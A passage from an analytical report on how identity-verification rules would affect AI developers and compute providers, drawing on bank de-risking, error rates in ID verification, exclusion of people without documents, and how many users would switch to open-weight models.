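| Renter of 760 H100s | $2.7 million | $27 million, twice the rent | 1 in 10 |
| The same renter, if the data center loses its chip supply | $2.7 million | $1 billion, an assumed loss | 1 in 375 |

If a fine were the only penalty, a data center would tolerate a lot of risk from a large renter. Officials can count each transaction as a separate violation, but that would change little for the renter, because the total fine would still depend on the rent.

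Under the November rule, a data center that serves covered customers without a license could lose access to new chips. That would be much worse than a fine, and the data center might not survive it. This is the closest AI equivalent to a bank losing access to dollars. Model developers fear something similar because the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic disable two models.

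Fines also don't capture a developer's full potential loss. If a customer used a model to help cause an epidemic, the developer could face lawsuits and new laws that cost more than any penalty now in force. A developer that takes this risk seriously would assign a very large L to a small group of requests, mostly in biology and cybersecurity.

So far, no AI provider appears to have paid a large fine for failing to identify a customer. In banking, the rules existed for decades before correspondent banks withdrew in large numbers, which happened once the penalties became large. An identity law for AI might likewise change little in its first years, until a regulator penalizes a provider heavily enough to deter others.

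### What each customer is worth

An AI developer has already paid to train its model, so each additional subscriber earns it the subscription price minus the cost of answering their requests. That margin is usually better than the margin on a small correspondent account. AI companies also want to grow, whereas many banks wanted to shrink after 2008. If business strategy was as important as the correspondent banks said, this difference matters a lot, because a growing company has more reason to spend money on keeping a doubtful customer.

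Two groups of customers are exceptions. The first is people on free plans. They bring in no subscription revenue, so any required check makes them less attractive, and a developer might end free access where checks are expensive. The second is customers of a data center that has more demand than its chips can meet. If the next customer in the queue would pay the same rent, the data center loses nothing by refusing a complicated one, and even a modest legal bill is enough reason to refuse. It would then prefer an American company to a Singaporean one with a Chinese shareholder, whatever the actual risk.

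A company could also drop a small country because it would earn too little there to cover the cost of legal advice. On the assumptions in the table, a chat company would earn $11,700 a year from a country of 10,000 people where 1% subscribe. If legal advice about that country costs $20,000, the company would do better to leave it out. At the same subscription rate, a country of 100,000 people would bring in $117,000, so the company would keep serving it.

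This cost does not currently seem to keep AI companies out of small countries. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both included Fiji, Samoa, Tonga and Tuvalu (population about 10,000), the same islands that correspondent banks were leaving, in their lists of supported countries.

### Resellers in the place of respondent banks

A company that resells compute or model access is in the same position as a respondent bank. Its supplier earns a thin wholesale margin, relies on the reseller to check customers, and may be blamed if those checks fail. The problem can repeat further down the chain, because a reseller can sell to another reseller.

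Suppose 1 user in 10,000 would commit a serious violation in a given year. A reseller with 5,000 users then has about a 39% chance of having at least one violator that year. The supplier would face the same chance if it served those users directly, but it could investigate each user and close only the violator's account. If it knows only the reseller, it may have to either keep or cut off all 5,000. A correspondent bank faces the same choice with a respondent bank's depositors.

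How much a supplier can learn about its customers' customers depends on what it sells. A correspondent bank sees the names on a payment but can't see whether an invoice for machine parts is genuine. A model developer may not know who is asking, but it receives the request itself, and a request to write ransomware is much more revealing than an invoice. The developer could also ask a reseller to attach a code to each user's requests, which would let it block one person without knowing their name. A developer can therefore keep a reseller as a customer more easily than a correspondent can keep a respondent bank.

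A compute provider is in a worse position than either, because it may see neither the final users nor what they are doing. If it is responsible for its resellers' checks, as the 2024 proposal would have required, its safest course is to keep a few large resellers with good lawyers and drop the rest. De-risking would then favor incumbent resellers, even if every reseller checked its customers equally well.

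### Proving that the checks were good enough

A bank that accepts some customers from a country has to defend each decision to examiners, possibly years later and after one of those customers has turned out to be a criminal. Refusing them all is easier to defend because the bank can show exactly what it did. If examiners can't easily distinguish a careful check from a careless one, the bank also gets little credit for being careful, which makes refusing everyone more attractive.

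AI providers would have the same problem, and at first it would be worse. Bank supervisors have published manuals and decades of decisions, while regulators have little experience judging whether a cloud company asked its customers enough questions. Under the November chip rule, a supplier that gets a vague answer about ownership can investigate further or refuse the customer, but it cannot be certain that any amount of investigation will be enough.

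The rule does give suppliers a definite thing to check, where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Checking takes minutes for a well-known company but may take weeks for a private company with owners in several countries. A supplier that wants to avoid the work might therefore turn away customers with complicated ownership, including many legitimate ones.

A model developer can produce better evidence than a bank that it took care, because it can record what a customer asked, what the model answered and which requests the safeguards blocked. A bank can show that it examined a respondent bank, but it can't reconstruct what the respondent's customers did with the money.

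### Countries and owners that AI companies already refuse

AI companies refused to serve whole countries before any government made them identify their users. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and people elsewhere are not supposed to have accounts. Neither list has included China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would start blocking their API access in July.

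Anthropic already restricted access by location, and in September 2025 it said it would also stop serving any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. That threshold is higher than the 25% at which American banks have to identify a company's owner, but a bank only has to record the owner, while Anthropic refuses to serve the company.

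The ban fits the definition of de-risking because it applies to a class of companies, regardless of what any particular company has done. But the profit test does not explain it well. Correspondent banks gave up accounts that earned them almost nothing, whereas an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, at a time when its annualized revenue was about $5 billion. Anthropic's stated concerns were also more about national security and competition than about fines. It said that Chinese law could compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to develop competing ones.

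The country bans also have mixed reasons. US sanctions leave companies little choice but to block users in North Korea. No such law required OpenAI to refuse ordinary users in China, where the government itself restricts foreign chatbots.

Identity checks could make these bans either wider or narrower. A developer that has to know who owns each customer will find more Chinese owners and refuse more companies. But a developer that now refuses all of Hong Kong might serve a particular researcher there if it could verify who they were. Banks have had detailed customer checks for decades and still withdrew from countries, so better information alone was not enough to keep them there.

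### How data centers have responded to the November rule

The chip rule is the first real test of how AI providers react to a strict duty to know their customers. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business, much of which may reflect compliance rather than a retreat from the market. For example, a data center that stops renting 2,000 chips to a Chinese company while it waits for a license is complying with the rule.

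De-risking would mean that providers refuse customers the rule allows. A Chinese-owned company that wants 50 H100s is far below the threshold, as is a Singaporean company with one Chinese minority shareholder. The SemiAnalysis total does not show how many such customers lost a contract. Whether providers refuse them over the next year would indicate whether de-risking is happening.

The rule gives data centers several reasons to turn away small Chinese customers. It is unclear how to count several small customers, so an operator that accepts them could cross the threshold by accident, and the simplest way to avoid that is to refuse them all. Morrison Foerster advised data center operators and cloud companies to review their customer checks, contracts and enforcement risk promptly, and noted predictions of intense oversight by Congress. An operator that reads this advice may prefer to avoid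 small Chinese customers until the final rule settles how to count them.

Morrison Foerster suggests a middle course, in which operators consider separating the compute for covered customers. An operator with several sites could serve those customers from a site that is not linked to the others and stays under the threshold. This is harder for an operator with a single building, so small data centers may be more likely than large ones to refuse such customers, whereas in banking the large institutions led the withdrawal.

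### Limiting a customer instead of refusing one

A developer can also offer a less dangerous product to a customer it has doubts about. Suppose a customer brings in $1,200 a year after costs, with a 1 in 50,000 chance that its use of the full model will cost the developer $100 million. The expected loss is $2,000, so the developer should refuse. If safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in 500,000, the expected loss falls to $200 and the developer can expect to make $1,000. The customer loses some help with biology or cybersecurity but keeps everything else. Anthropic's public and restricted versions of the same model work roughly this way.

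Banks can limit accounts too, for example by refusing to handle a respondent's dollar payments. But those payments are often what the respondent needs most, and the furniture maker in Sarajevo has little use for an account that can't receive money from Chicago. Most chatbot users, by contrast, don't need the capabilities a developer would restrict.

Model developers can offer a doubtful customer a restricted model instead of cutting the customer off. This is a strong reason to expect less de-risking than in banking, at least while the penalties concern dangerous uses. Restricting the model would not help if a law punished developers for serving the wrong person at all, as sanctions do, because a restricted model is still a service. Compute providers can limit a doubtful customer only more crudely, by renting it fewer chips, because they cannot rent it chips that block harmful programs.

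## People and organizations that identity checks shut out

A provider can keep a customer it has doubts about by offering a restricted model, but some lawful customers get no access at all. They may have no document that the provider accepts, the software may reject a genuine document, or they may refuse to hand one over. Others prove who they are but still lose their accounts because the provider rates them as too risky.

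### No acceptable document

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The total was 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. More than half of the people without ID are children whose births were never registered, so probably fewer than 400 million are adults. Nearly all adults in most regions now have an ID. The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% of adults have one, and the share is below 70% in nine countries there.

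Banks can do little for people without ID, even if they want to. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, an earlier collection, found that 65 of the 73 countries with data required the national ID to open an account. Getting that ID can require other papers first. In countries where women are much less likely than men to have an ID, Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) found that 47% of women without one blamed the distance to a registration center and 42% blamed missing paperwork.

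Interviewers who collected the latest ID figures also asked adults without an account why they had none. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the question was about mobile money, the most common reason was a lack of money, which 59% named, and missing documents came second. In India, 31% named missing documents, the least common of the six reasons listed. About 10% of Indian adults have no account, so those who named missing documents make up about 3% of the country's adults.

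These answers can overstate the effect of document rules, because people could give more than one reason and most did. Someone who lacks both money and documents might not open an account even if the bank stopped requiring documents.

They can also understate it. A person with no money may never visit a bank, and so never learn that it would have refused her papers. In India, the most common reason people gave for not having an account was that a relative already had one, which may hide cases where only the relative had an ID. Worldwide, only about a third of people without an ID reported difficulty using financial services. That is surprisingly low given how many countries require an ID to open an account. Many of these people had probably never tried to open one.

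AI companies' document lists exclude a somewhat different group. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses and national, state or provincial ID cards from most countries. It refuses digital IDs, student cards, employee badges and temporary paper IDs. Students in many countries can use a national ID card instead of a student card, but Britain issues none, so a British student without a passport or driver's license may have no acceptable document. An asylum seeker with only a temporary paper certificate would probably fail the check too.

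OpenAI has similar exclusions but also lists residence permits and employment authorization cards, which help migrants who can't renew a passport. But the document must come from a country OpenAI supports, and OpenAI also says "your country's government" must have issued it. It is therefore unclear whether a Russian in Berlin could use a German residence permit. When someone asked about Russian documents in the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, another user could only suggest trying one.

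Small companies can lack documents as well. Three programmers in Lagos who are testing an idea may not have registered a company yet, so they would have no registration number if OpenAI asked for one. New British charities have a similar problem with banks. In its *Charity Banking Report* (2026), CFG, a membership body for charity finance staff, asks regulators to help charities that need a bank account before they can get a registration number.

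The 800 million figure is a poor estimate of how many people an identity check for AI access would exclude. In many developing countries, about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so many of them couldn't use a chatbot anyway. Among people who already use AI, an expired passport or the wrong kind of document is probably a more common problem than having no ID.

### A genuine document that fails

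Some of the best evidence on error rates comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a sign-in service for US government websites. Its researchers and outside colleagues had nearly 4,000 volunteers try five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. They counted it as a false rejection when a product turned away a volunteer who had presented their own ID.

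*GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*, from Biometric Update, reports results for five identity-check products. Two performed equally well across demographic groups, though one of them still wrongly rejected about 10.5% of people. Two others performed worse for at least one group, and one of these rejected Black volunteers and people with darker skin more often than others. The fifth wrongly rejected 53.1% of people, with a margin of error of 8.2 points.

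The preliminary results in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) show that accuracy depends heavily on the supplier. Because they are preliminary and the researchers did not name the products, they can't be used to estimate Persona's error rate. GSA also planned to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections. If so, users in poor countries would be falsely rejected more often. An AI company also has to read documents from many more countries, and in many more scripts, than an American government website does.

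In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Chenchaohsun describes a verification that failed because of a language mismatch in the software that reads the document. The page then locked, so Chenchaohsun could not try again with a passport. In another thread, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reports being rejected on the first attempt with no option to retry. Forums attract people with problems, so these posts can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

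Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and offers a form for people who use them all up. A second attempt can fix a blurred photograph, but it is unlikely to help people with a kind of face that the software is bad at matching.

Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another fail an identity check at first. Bad photographs cause nine-tenths of the failures in the first group and half in the second, and the rest happen because the software matches those people's faces poorly. If retries solve every photograph problem and no matching problem, 1% of the first group and 10% of the second remain locked out. The second group's failure rate has gone from twice the first group's to ten times as high. A company that reports only its overall pass rate could miss this disparity.

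Switching companies may not help either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to check identities. A person whose face or passport Persona's software can't read may fail both companies' checks.

### Refusing to hand over the data

Some people have a valid document but good reason not to photograph it, because the scan can be stolen. In September 2026, a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of identity documents belonging to more than 170 million people in North America. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) traces the scans to a breach at IDScan.net, an identity verification company, that exposed more than 153 million driver's licenses, including the US defense secretary's. The company confirmed the breach within about a week (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). Nexus also advertised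 more than 3 million travel documents (Torpey, 2026, *Identity Verification Is Broken*).

In November, members of Congress wrote to IDScan.net and four other verification companies, including Persona, about how they store, share and delete such data. The members urged all five to collect less and keep it for less time. They did not accuse Persona of a breach.

Thieves have also reached identity documents through companies' support staff. In 2025, a breach at a customer service contractor for Discord exposed the government IDs of users who had appealed a decision about their age, according to Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025). Adults who send in a document to correct ChatGPT's estimate of their age take a similar risk. Also in 2025, criminals bribed support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customers' data, including images of their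 IDs. Geudens uses the case to argue in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (2026) that compulsory identity checks create targets for thieves. Geudens is a committed opponent of such rules, but it is true that customers can't replace a face or a date of birth as they can a stolen password.

Deleting the images quickly reduces this risk, but it does less for people who fear their government more than thieves. Anthropic says it will not share verification data with others unless valid legal process requires it. That exception is unremarkable for most users, but a journalist who investigates officials in her own country may worry that a court order could link her name to her questions, and a dissident may not trust the courts at all. In countries that OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve, users who get around the block are already breaking the rules, and an identity check would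 probably end their access.

People with no unusual secrets also refuse to identify themselves. In the countries that Women's World Banking examined, 23% of women without an ID said discomfort with sharing personal data was one reason they didn't have one.

Others might pass the check and then ask fewer questions. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. Wikipedia had not asked those readers for their names, so the study measures fear of surveillance, not the effect of identity checks. But users who have shown their passports to use a chatbot have a more concrete reason for caution, and people tell chatbots more than they reveal by opening an encyclopedia page. Someone who stops asking about an illness or an abusive partner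 loses part of the service, but the company's count of active accounts would not change.

### Customers who are rated too risky

A bank may consider charities, refugees and money-transfer firms bad risks even when they can prove their identity. The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services. For most of them, this was an inconvenience. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that transfers were late for 37% and fees rose for 33%, while 6% had lost an account and 10% had been refused one.

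In CFG's 2026 survey of British charities, 53% of the 2,416 respondents said that changing the people authorized to sign for an account was a challenge, down from 75% in 2024. CFG also found that only 5% of small charities reported difficulty opening an account. Respondents chose to take part, and more than two-thirds were from youth groups, mostly Girlguiding units, so the results do not represent all charities, but they do show that checks burden organizations run by volunteers. Banks often ask for identification from every trustee, including those who never sign anything, and 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey had to visit a branch in person, according to *Charity Banking Challenges 2024* (2024).

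OpenAI's checks could cause volunteers a problem that banks' checks do not, because each person can verify only one account or organization. A volunteer who looks after the software of three small charities would have to find two other people willing to show their passports.

Official encouragement has evidently not been enough to get all EU banks to serve asylum seekers. The European Banking Authority (2016), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, acknowledged that some of their identity papers were unreliable and that many came from places with a high risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. It still wanted banks to offer them basic services, partly because it considered this central to fighting those crimes. Six years later, it found that some banks were shutting asylum seekers out in mishandled attempts to follow the rules, Jones (2022) reports in *Asylum seekers shut out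 of financial system by some EU banks*. A more recent report from the Authority, quoted by AML Intelligence, ranks unwarranted de-risking as the third most important issue for consumers and names migrants, refugees and homeless people among those affected.

In the best-known case involving remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings home, the British bank Barclays announced in May 2013 that it would close the accounts of almost 250 of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Somalia had few banks, so its people depended on these firms. Barclays cited the "well-known risks" of money laundering and terrorist financing in the business, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. Dahabshiil, the largest remittance firm in the Horn of Africa, won a court injunction that kept its account open for a time.

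Dahabshiil had sued Barclays on competition grounds, complaining chiefly, according to VOA, that the bank planned to drop hundreds of firms but keep certain others. The Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector* reports that smaller firms serving one ethnic or national community had particular difficulty keeping a bank. A Somali nurse in London could therefore pass every identity check and still lose her way of sending money home if Barclays dropped the firm she used.

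The nearest AI equivalent is a customer that loses service because its supplier loses its account. If an AI developer cut off a small company that provides translation software to refugee groups, the groups would lose the service even though they never applied to the developer. OpenAI may also screen organizations for risk, but there are no published figures on how many it has turned down or why.

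Independent researchers are at a disadvantage even without a bad rating, because reviewers use an employer's name, registration and security policy to help decide whether a request for dangerous capabilities is legitimate. Anthropic limits freelance security researchers to the lowest level of access and doesn't give independent biologists access to Mythos at all.

### How small rates add up

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million lawful users and a new law requires it to identify all of them. Assume that 2% have no acceptable document, and that 5% of the others refuse to show theirs. Of those who try, 10% fail at first, close to the rate of the GSA product that rejected 10.5%. Of those who fail, 80% pass when they retry, and staff approve half of the rest on appeal. The company then uses a risk rating to reject 1 in 1,000 of the people it has verified.

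| Reason for the loss | Users who reach this step | Users lost |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable document | 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Refusal to show it | 98,000,000 | 4,900,000 |
| Failed verification, after retries and appeals | 93,100,000 | 931,000 |
| Risk rating | 92,169,000 | 92,000 |
| Total | | 7,923,000 |

In this example, nearly 8% of lawful users lose access, although no single rule excludes more than 5%. The largest and least certain figure is the share of users who refuse. If only 1% refused, the total losing access would fall to about 4 million. All the percentages except the initial failure rate are guesses made for the example.

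Reviewing appeals from the roughly 1.9 million people still locked out after retries would take about 310,000 hours at ten minutes each, or a year's work for about 170 people. A company that did not hire those reviewers would lose another 931,000 users. With the worst product in the GSA test, which had a 53% rejection rate, the same retry and appeal rates would leave 4.9 million people with failed checks instead of 931,000.

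Suppose the service also has 10,000 users who would commit a serious violation. Even if the law stopped all of them, it would shut out almost 800 lawful users for each violator stopped. The law could still be justified, since one successful attack on a hospital may do more harm than 800 people suffer by changing chatbots. But the ratio falls sharply if the company can choose whom to ask for identification. If it asks only the 1% of lawful users who look suspicious, along with half of the violators, it loses about 79,000 lawful users and can stop up to 5,000 violators, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

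### What a user loses

Current checks are much closer to that second case. Most chatbot users have probably never had to show an identity document, and many of those who decline to show one can still use a limited service, such as ChatGPT's teen version.

Losing access to a top AI model is also usually less serious than losing a bank account. People need an account to receive wages, pay rent and, as the European Banking Authority puts it, participate in the economy. Someone who loses Claude can switch to another chatbot the same day, and may notice little difference when writing a letter or asking a homework question. Although financial exclusion is a useful guide to who might fail an AI check, most of those people would suffer less than people who lose a bank account.

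The comparison is closer for people whose income depends on one model. A developer who has built a product on OpenAI's interface may need weeks to rebuild it on another, and a freelance security researcher with a weaker model has to compete with firms that have the best one. A legal duty to check identity would also make the loss worse for everyone else if it applied to every provider and left no limited service for unverified users. A user who failed one company's check would then face another at the next company, possibly run by the same supplier.

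## How many users would leave, and where they would go

Identity checks will lead some users to look for a provider that doesn't require them, including some users who could have passed. How many leave depends mostly on how good the alternatives are. The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones, and most people who could switch to them have not yet faced an identity check.

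### The user's choice

Let A be what the checked model's advantage over the best unchecked one is worth to a user over a year, after allowing for any difference in price. Let B be the burden of the check, in time and lost privacy, and r the chance of failing it. The user takes the check if:

(1 − r) × A > B

Suppose a user values the advantage at $60, the ten minutes the check takes at $5, and keeping a passport scan off a company's servers at $40. If the check has a 10% chance of failing, the expected benefit is $54, which exceeds the $45 burden, so the user takes the check. If the chance is 30%, the expected benefit falls to $42 and the user doesn't try. Unreliable software can therefore deter people it would have accepted.

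The next example leaves out the chance of failure and measures the advantage by how many months the unchecked model is behind. All the figures are invented.

| Type of user | Share of users | Yearly value of each month of lead | Burden of the check | Leaves if the gap is shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, relaxed about privacy | 75% | $5 | $5 | 1 month |
| Casual, protective of privacy | 5% | $5 | $40 | 8 months |
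| Professional, relaxed about privacy | 18% | $100 | $20 | 6 days |
| Professional, protective of privacy | 2% | $100 | $400 | 4 months |

If the gap is nine months, nobody leaves. The share who leave is 5% at six months, 7% at three months and 82% at two weeks. It stays low and then jumps because most of these users mind the check only slightly, so they will accept it for a modest advantage but not for a negligible one.

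The example probably overstates departures in one respect, because it counts only one year of the service's advantage. A user usually completes the check once and keeps the advantage for as long as they use the service, so someone who expects to stay for three years has more reason to accept the check than the example suggests.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight one. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

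The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. An employer that forbids Chinese models therefore faces a gap of about six months instead of three.

The gap also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it fell another day behind each day after that. Among the earlier releases Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 started 130 days behind. A user deciding whether to complete an identity check may therefore face a different choice a month later.

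Other measurements give a similar range. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months on its index of general capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later narrowed to 2–3.5 months.

These scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind when the test questions were public, but eight to ten months behind when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without improving it as much on new problems. If the private tests measure ability more accurately, users would give up more by leaving than the headline figures suggest.

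The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Security researchers who can pass the vetting for the full version of a closed model therefore have more to gain from it than most users do. Those with only the public version may find that its safeguards block their work, in which case the open-weight model could be the better tool.

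Averages hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, led a ranking of website coding when it came out. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of it, which under the usual Elo formula means Fable would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

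So a web developer might give up nothing by switching, while a lawyer working with thousands of pages of contracts might give up a lot. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain most in repetitive automated tasks. Once a model can reliably sort a company's invoices, a more intelligent one adds little, so A is close to zero.

### Price, hardware and hosting

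Price already gives many customers a reason to leave. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60% as much. A company that spends $100,000 a year on the closed model could save $40,000 by switching, if its usage stayed the same. A company that has passed up that saving must value the closed model highly, and half an hour of paperwork is unlikely to make it switch. But the saving may not last. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

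An identity check matters more to people who pay little or nothing, because price gives them little reason to choose one model over another and they may use it for tasks that any good model can do. The company also loses the least money when these users leave.

Open-weight models are free to download, but running the best ones costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 of them, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour, those servers cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Smaller models need much less hardware, but in Mozilla's comparison, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best one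 that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

Most people would therefore use a company that hosts open-weight models and charges for each request. These hosts normally ask for an email address and a means of payment, as other cloud companies do. That is much less than a passport and a selfie, but the host can usually read the requests, and a bank card can be traced to a name. A user who leaves for privacy gains less from a hosted model than from one run at home, though running a model at home sacrifices the most capability.

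What a user gives up therefore depends on which companies have to check. The table uses the September scores:

| Who checks identity | Best unchecked alternative | Points below the top of the index |
|---|---|---|
| One or two developers of closed models | Another developer's closed model | Perhaps very few |
| All developers of closed models | A hosted open-weight model | 3 |
| All developers and hosts | A model on the user's own server | 10 |
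| All developers and hosts | A model on the user's own single chip | 23 |

The first row covers today's voluntary checks. A law requiring every developer and host to check customers' identities would leave users with much weaker alternatives, so a wider rule could displace a smaller share of the people it covers. That holds only if the rule also reaches foreign hosts. If it covered only American companies, users could get the same open-weight model from a host abroad without a check.

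### Usage figures and what people say online

Open-weight models are already in wide use. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, publishes how much text each model processes. According to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A Google model had received the most requests for 51 weeks until a DeepSeek model overtook it on August 3.

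OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Text volume is also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because a single automated program can process as much text as thousands of individuals, and cheap models attract that kind of work.

Mozilla also commissioned a survey of developers, which found that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. A developer who already uses both can avoid an identity check by sending more requests to the open model, without closing an account. A company that counted only account closures would therefore miss much of the displacement.

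The same survey gives some idea of what keeps developers from relying on open models. High infrastructure costs were a challenge for 27%, and 23% had difficulty deploying, hosting or scaling the models. Only 17% complained about poor performance. Open models were also used in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Better hosting services could therefore increase switching even if the capability gap stayed the same. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but these findings do not particularly favor its cause.

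Many people still pay for the strongest closed model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes a balance in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models then make those tasks cheap. Its author is one of the people still paying.

None of these figures shows that identity checks caused anyone to switch. OpenAI introduced its organization check in April 2025, and open-weight models gained users over the following year and a half, but they also became better and cheaper. The summer of 2026 is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's and Anthropic's identity requests became news in June, the same month the US government made Anthropic disable two of its models, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Any of these events could have sent customers to open-weight models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many users left after seeing an identity request.

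The available evidence consists of complaints. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026) ("AI giants tighten identity verification") describes how people reacted after a ChatGPT user in June posted a screenshot of an identity request. One commenter asked how this differed from opening a bank account, and another proposed switching to a local model immediately. The article notes that switching means accepting a less capable model.

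Comments like these are weak evidence of what users will do. People who don't mind an identity check have little reason to post about it, and posting about a plan to switch takes a few seconds, while setting up a local model can take an evening. Some commenters may never have been asked to verify their identity.

A company could measure how many users leave because of an identity check by showing the request to a random half of the users it planned to check and delaying it for the other half. It could then compare how many in each group were still active three months later. OpenAI and Anthropic may have done this privately, since companies often test changes to their sign-up pages this way.

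### Age checks on pornography sites

Researchers have measured switching in another market, online pornography. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring sites to verify that visitors were adults, and other states followed. The largest site, Pornhub, either checked ages or stopped serving those states. XVideos, a similar site based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google searches to track people's behavior. They first confirmed that searches for the two sites rose and fell with actual visits. They then estimated what searches in states with a law would have been without it, using data from states that had no such law. They published their hypotheses and method in advance, which makes it harder to select only the results that suit a theory.

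In the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below the estimate. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it, and searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, were 23.6% above. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same percentages.

Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos before the laws, so its 51% drop was a much larger number of searches than XVideos's 48% rise. For every 300 searches Pornhub had before a law, it lost 153 and XVideos gained 48, about a third of the lost searches. Some of the rest must have gone to other sites, as these two have only about 40% of the market, and some people may have stopped looking.

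For most states, though, the study measures the effect of blocking visitors rather than verifying their ages. Pornhub blocked access from nearly all the states that passed such laws after Louisiana, so people there could not choose whether to verify their age on the site. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, reports that by November 2025 the laws covered 25 states and that many other adult sites had also blocked access instead of verifying ages.

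Louisiana is the better comparison because Pornhub stayed and checked users' ages. The state's unusually private system could confirm that someone was over 18 without telling the site who they were. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 points across all the states. Searches for XVideos rose by about 24 points. Interest in VPNs rose sharply but soon faded. At least in Louisiana, a fairly light check seems to have reduced searches for the site about as much as a complete block did elsewhere.

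An AI company would probably lose a much smaller share. XVideos is free and offers nearly the same thing, so A was close to zero for most visitors and even a small burden made them leave. Many people are also more anxious about linking their name to pornography than to a chatbot, although that may not be true of those who discuss their health or marriage with a chatbot. Some of the lost visitors were also minors, whom the laws were meant to keep out. Lang and colleagues could not tell how many, because Google's data do not include ages.

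### Cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges are closer to AI companies because customers use them for work and money, and because some exchanges are better than others. Several operated for years without identifying their customers before they began checking identities.

ShapeShift, which swaps one cryptocurrency for another, introduced identity checks in 2018. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) counted its average daily transactions in the month before and the month after. The table shows the three "privacy coins", which are designed to make payments harder to trace:

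| Coin | Swaps from the coin, before and after | Change | Swaps into the coin, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monero | 136 to 47 | −65% | 316 to 62 | −80% |
| Dash | 128 to 81 | −37% | 103 to 42 | −59% |
| Zcash | 164 to 116 | −29% | 69 to 43 | −38% |

Monero and Dash fell more than any of the other six currencies in the comparison. The choice model predicts this, because customers who want an untraceable currency presumably value privacy highly, and so have a large B. But the comparison covers only two months and has no control group, and cryptocurrency prices fell heavily during 2018, so some of the decline might have happened without the checks.

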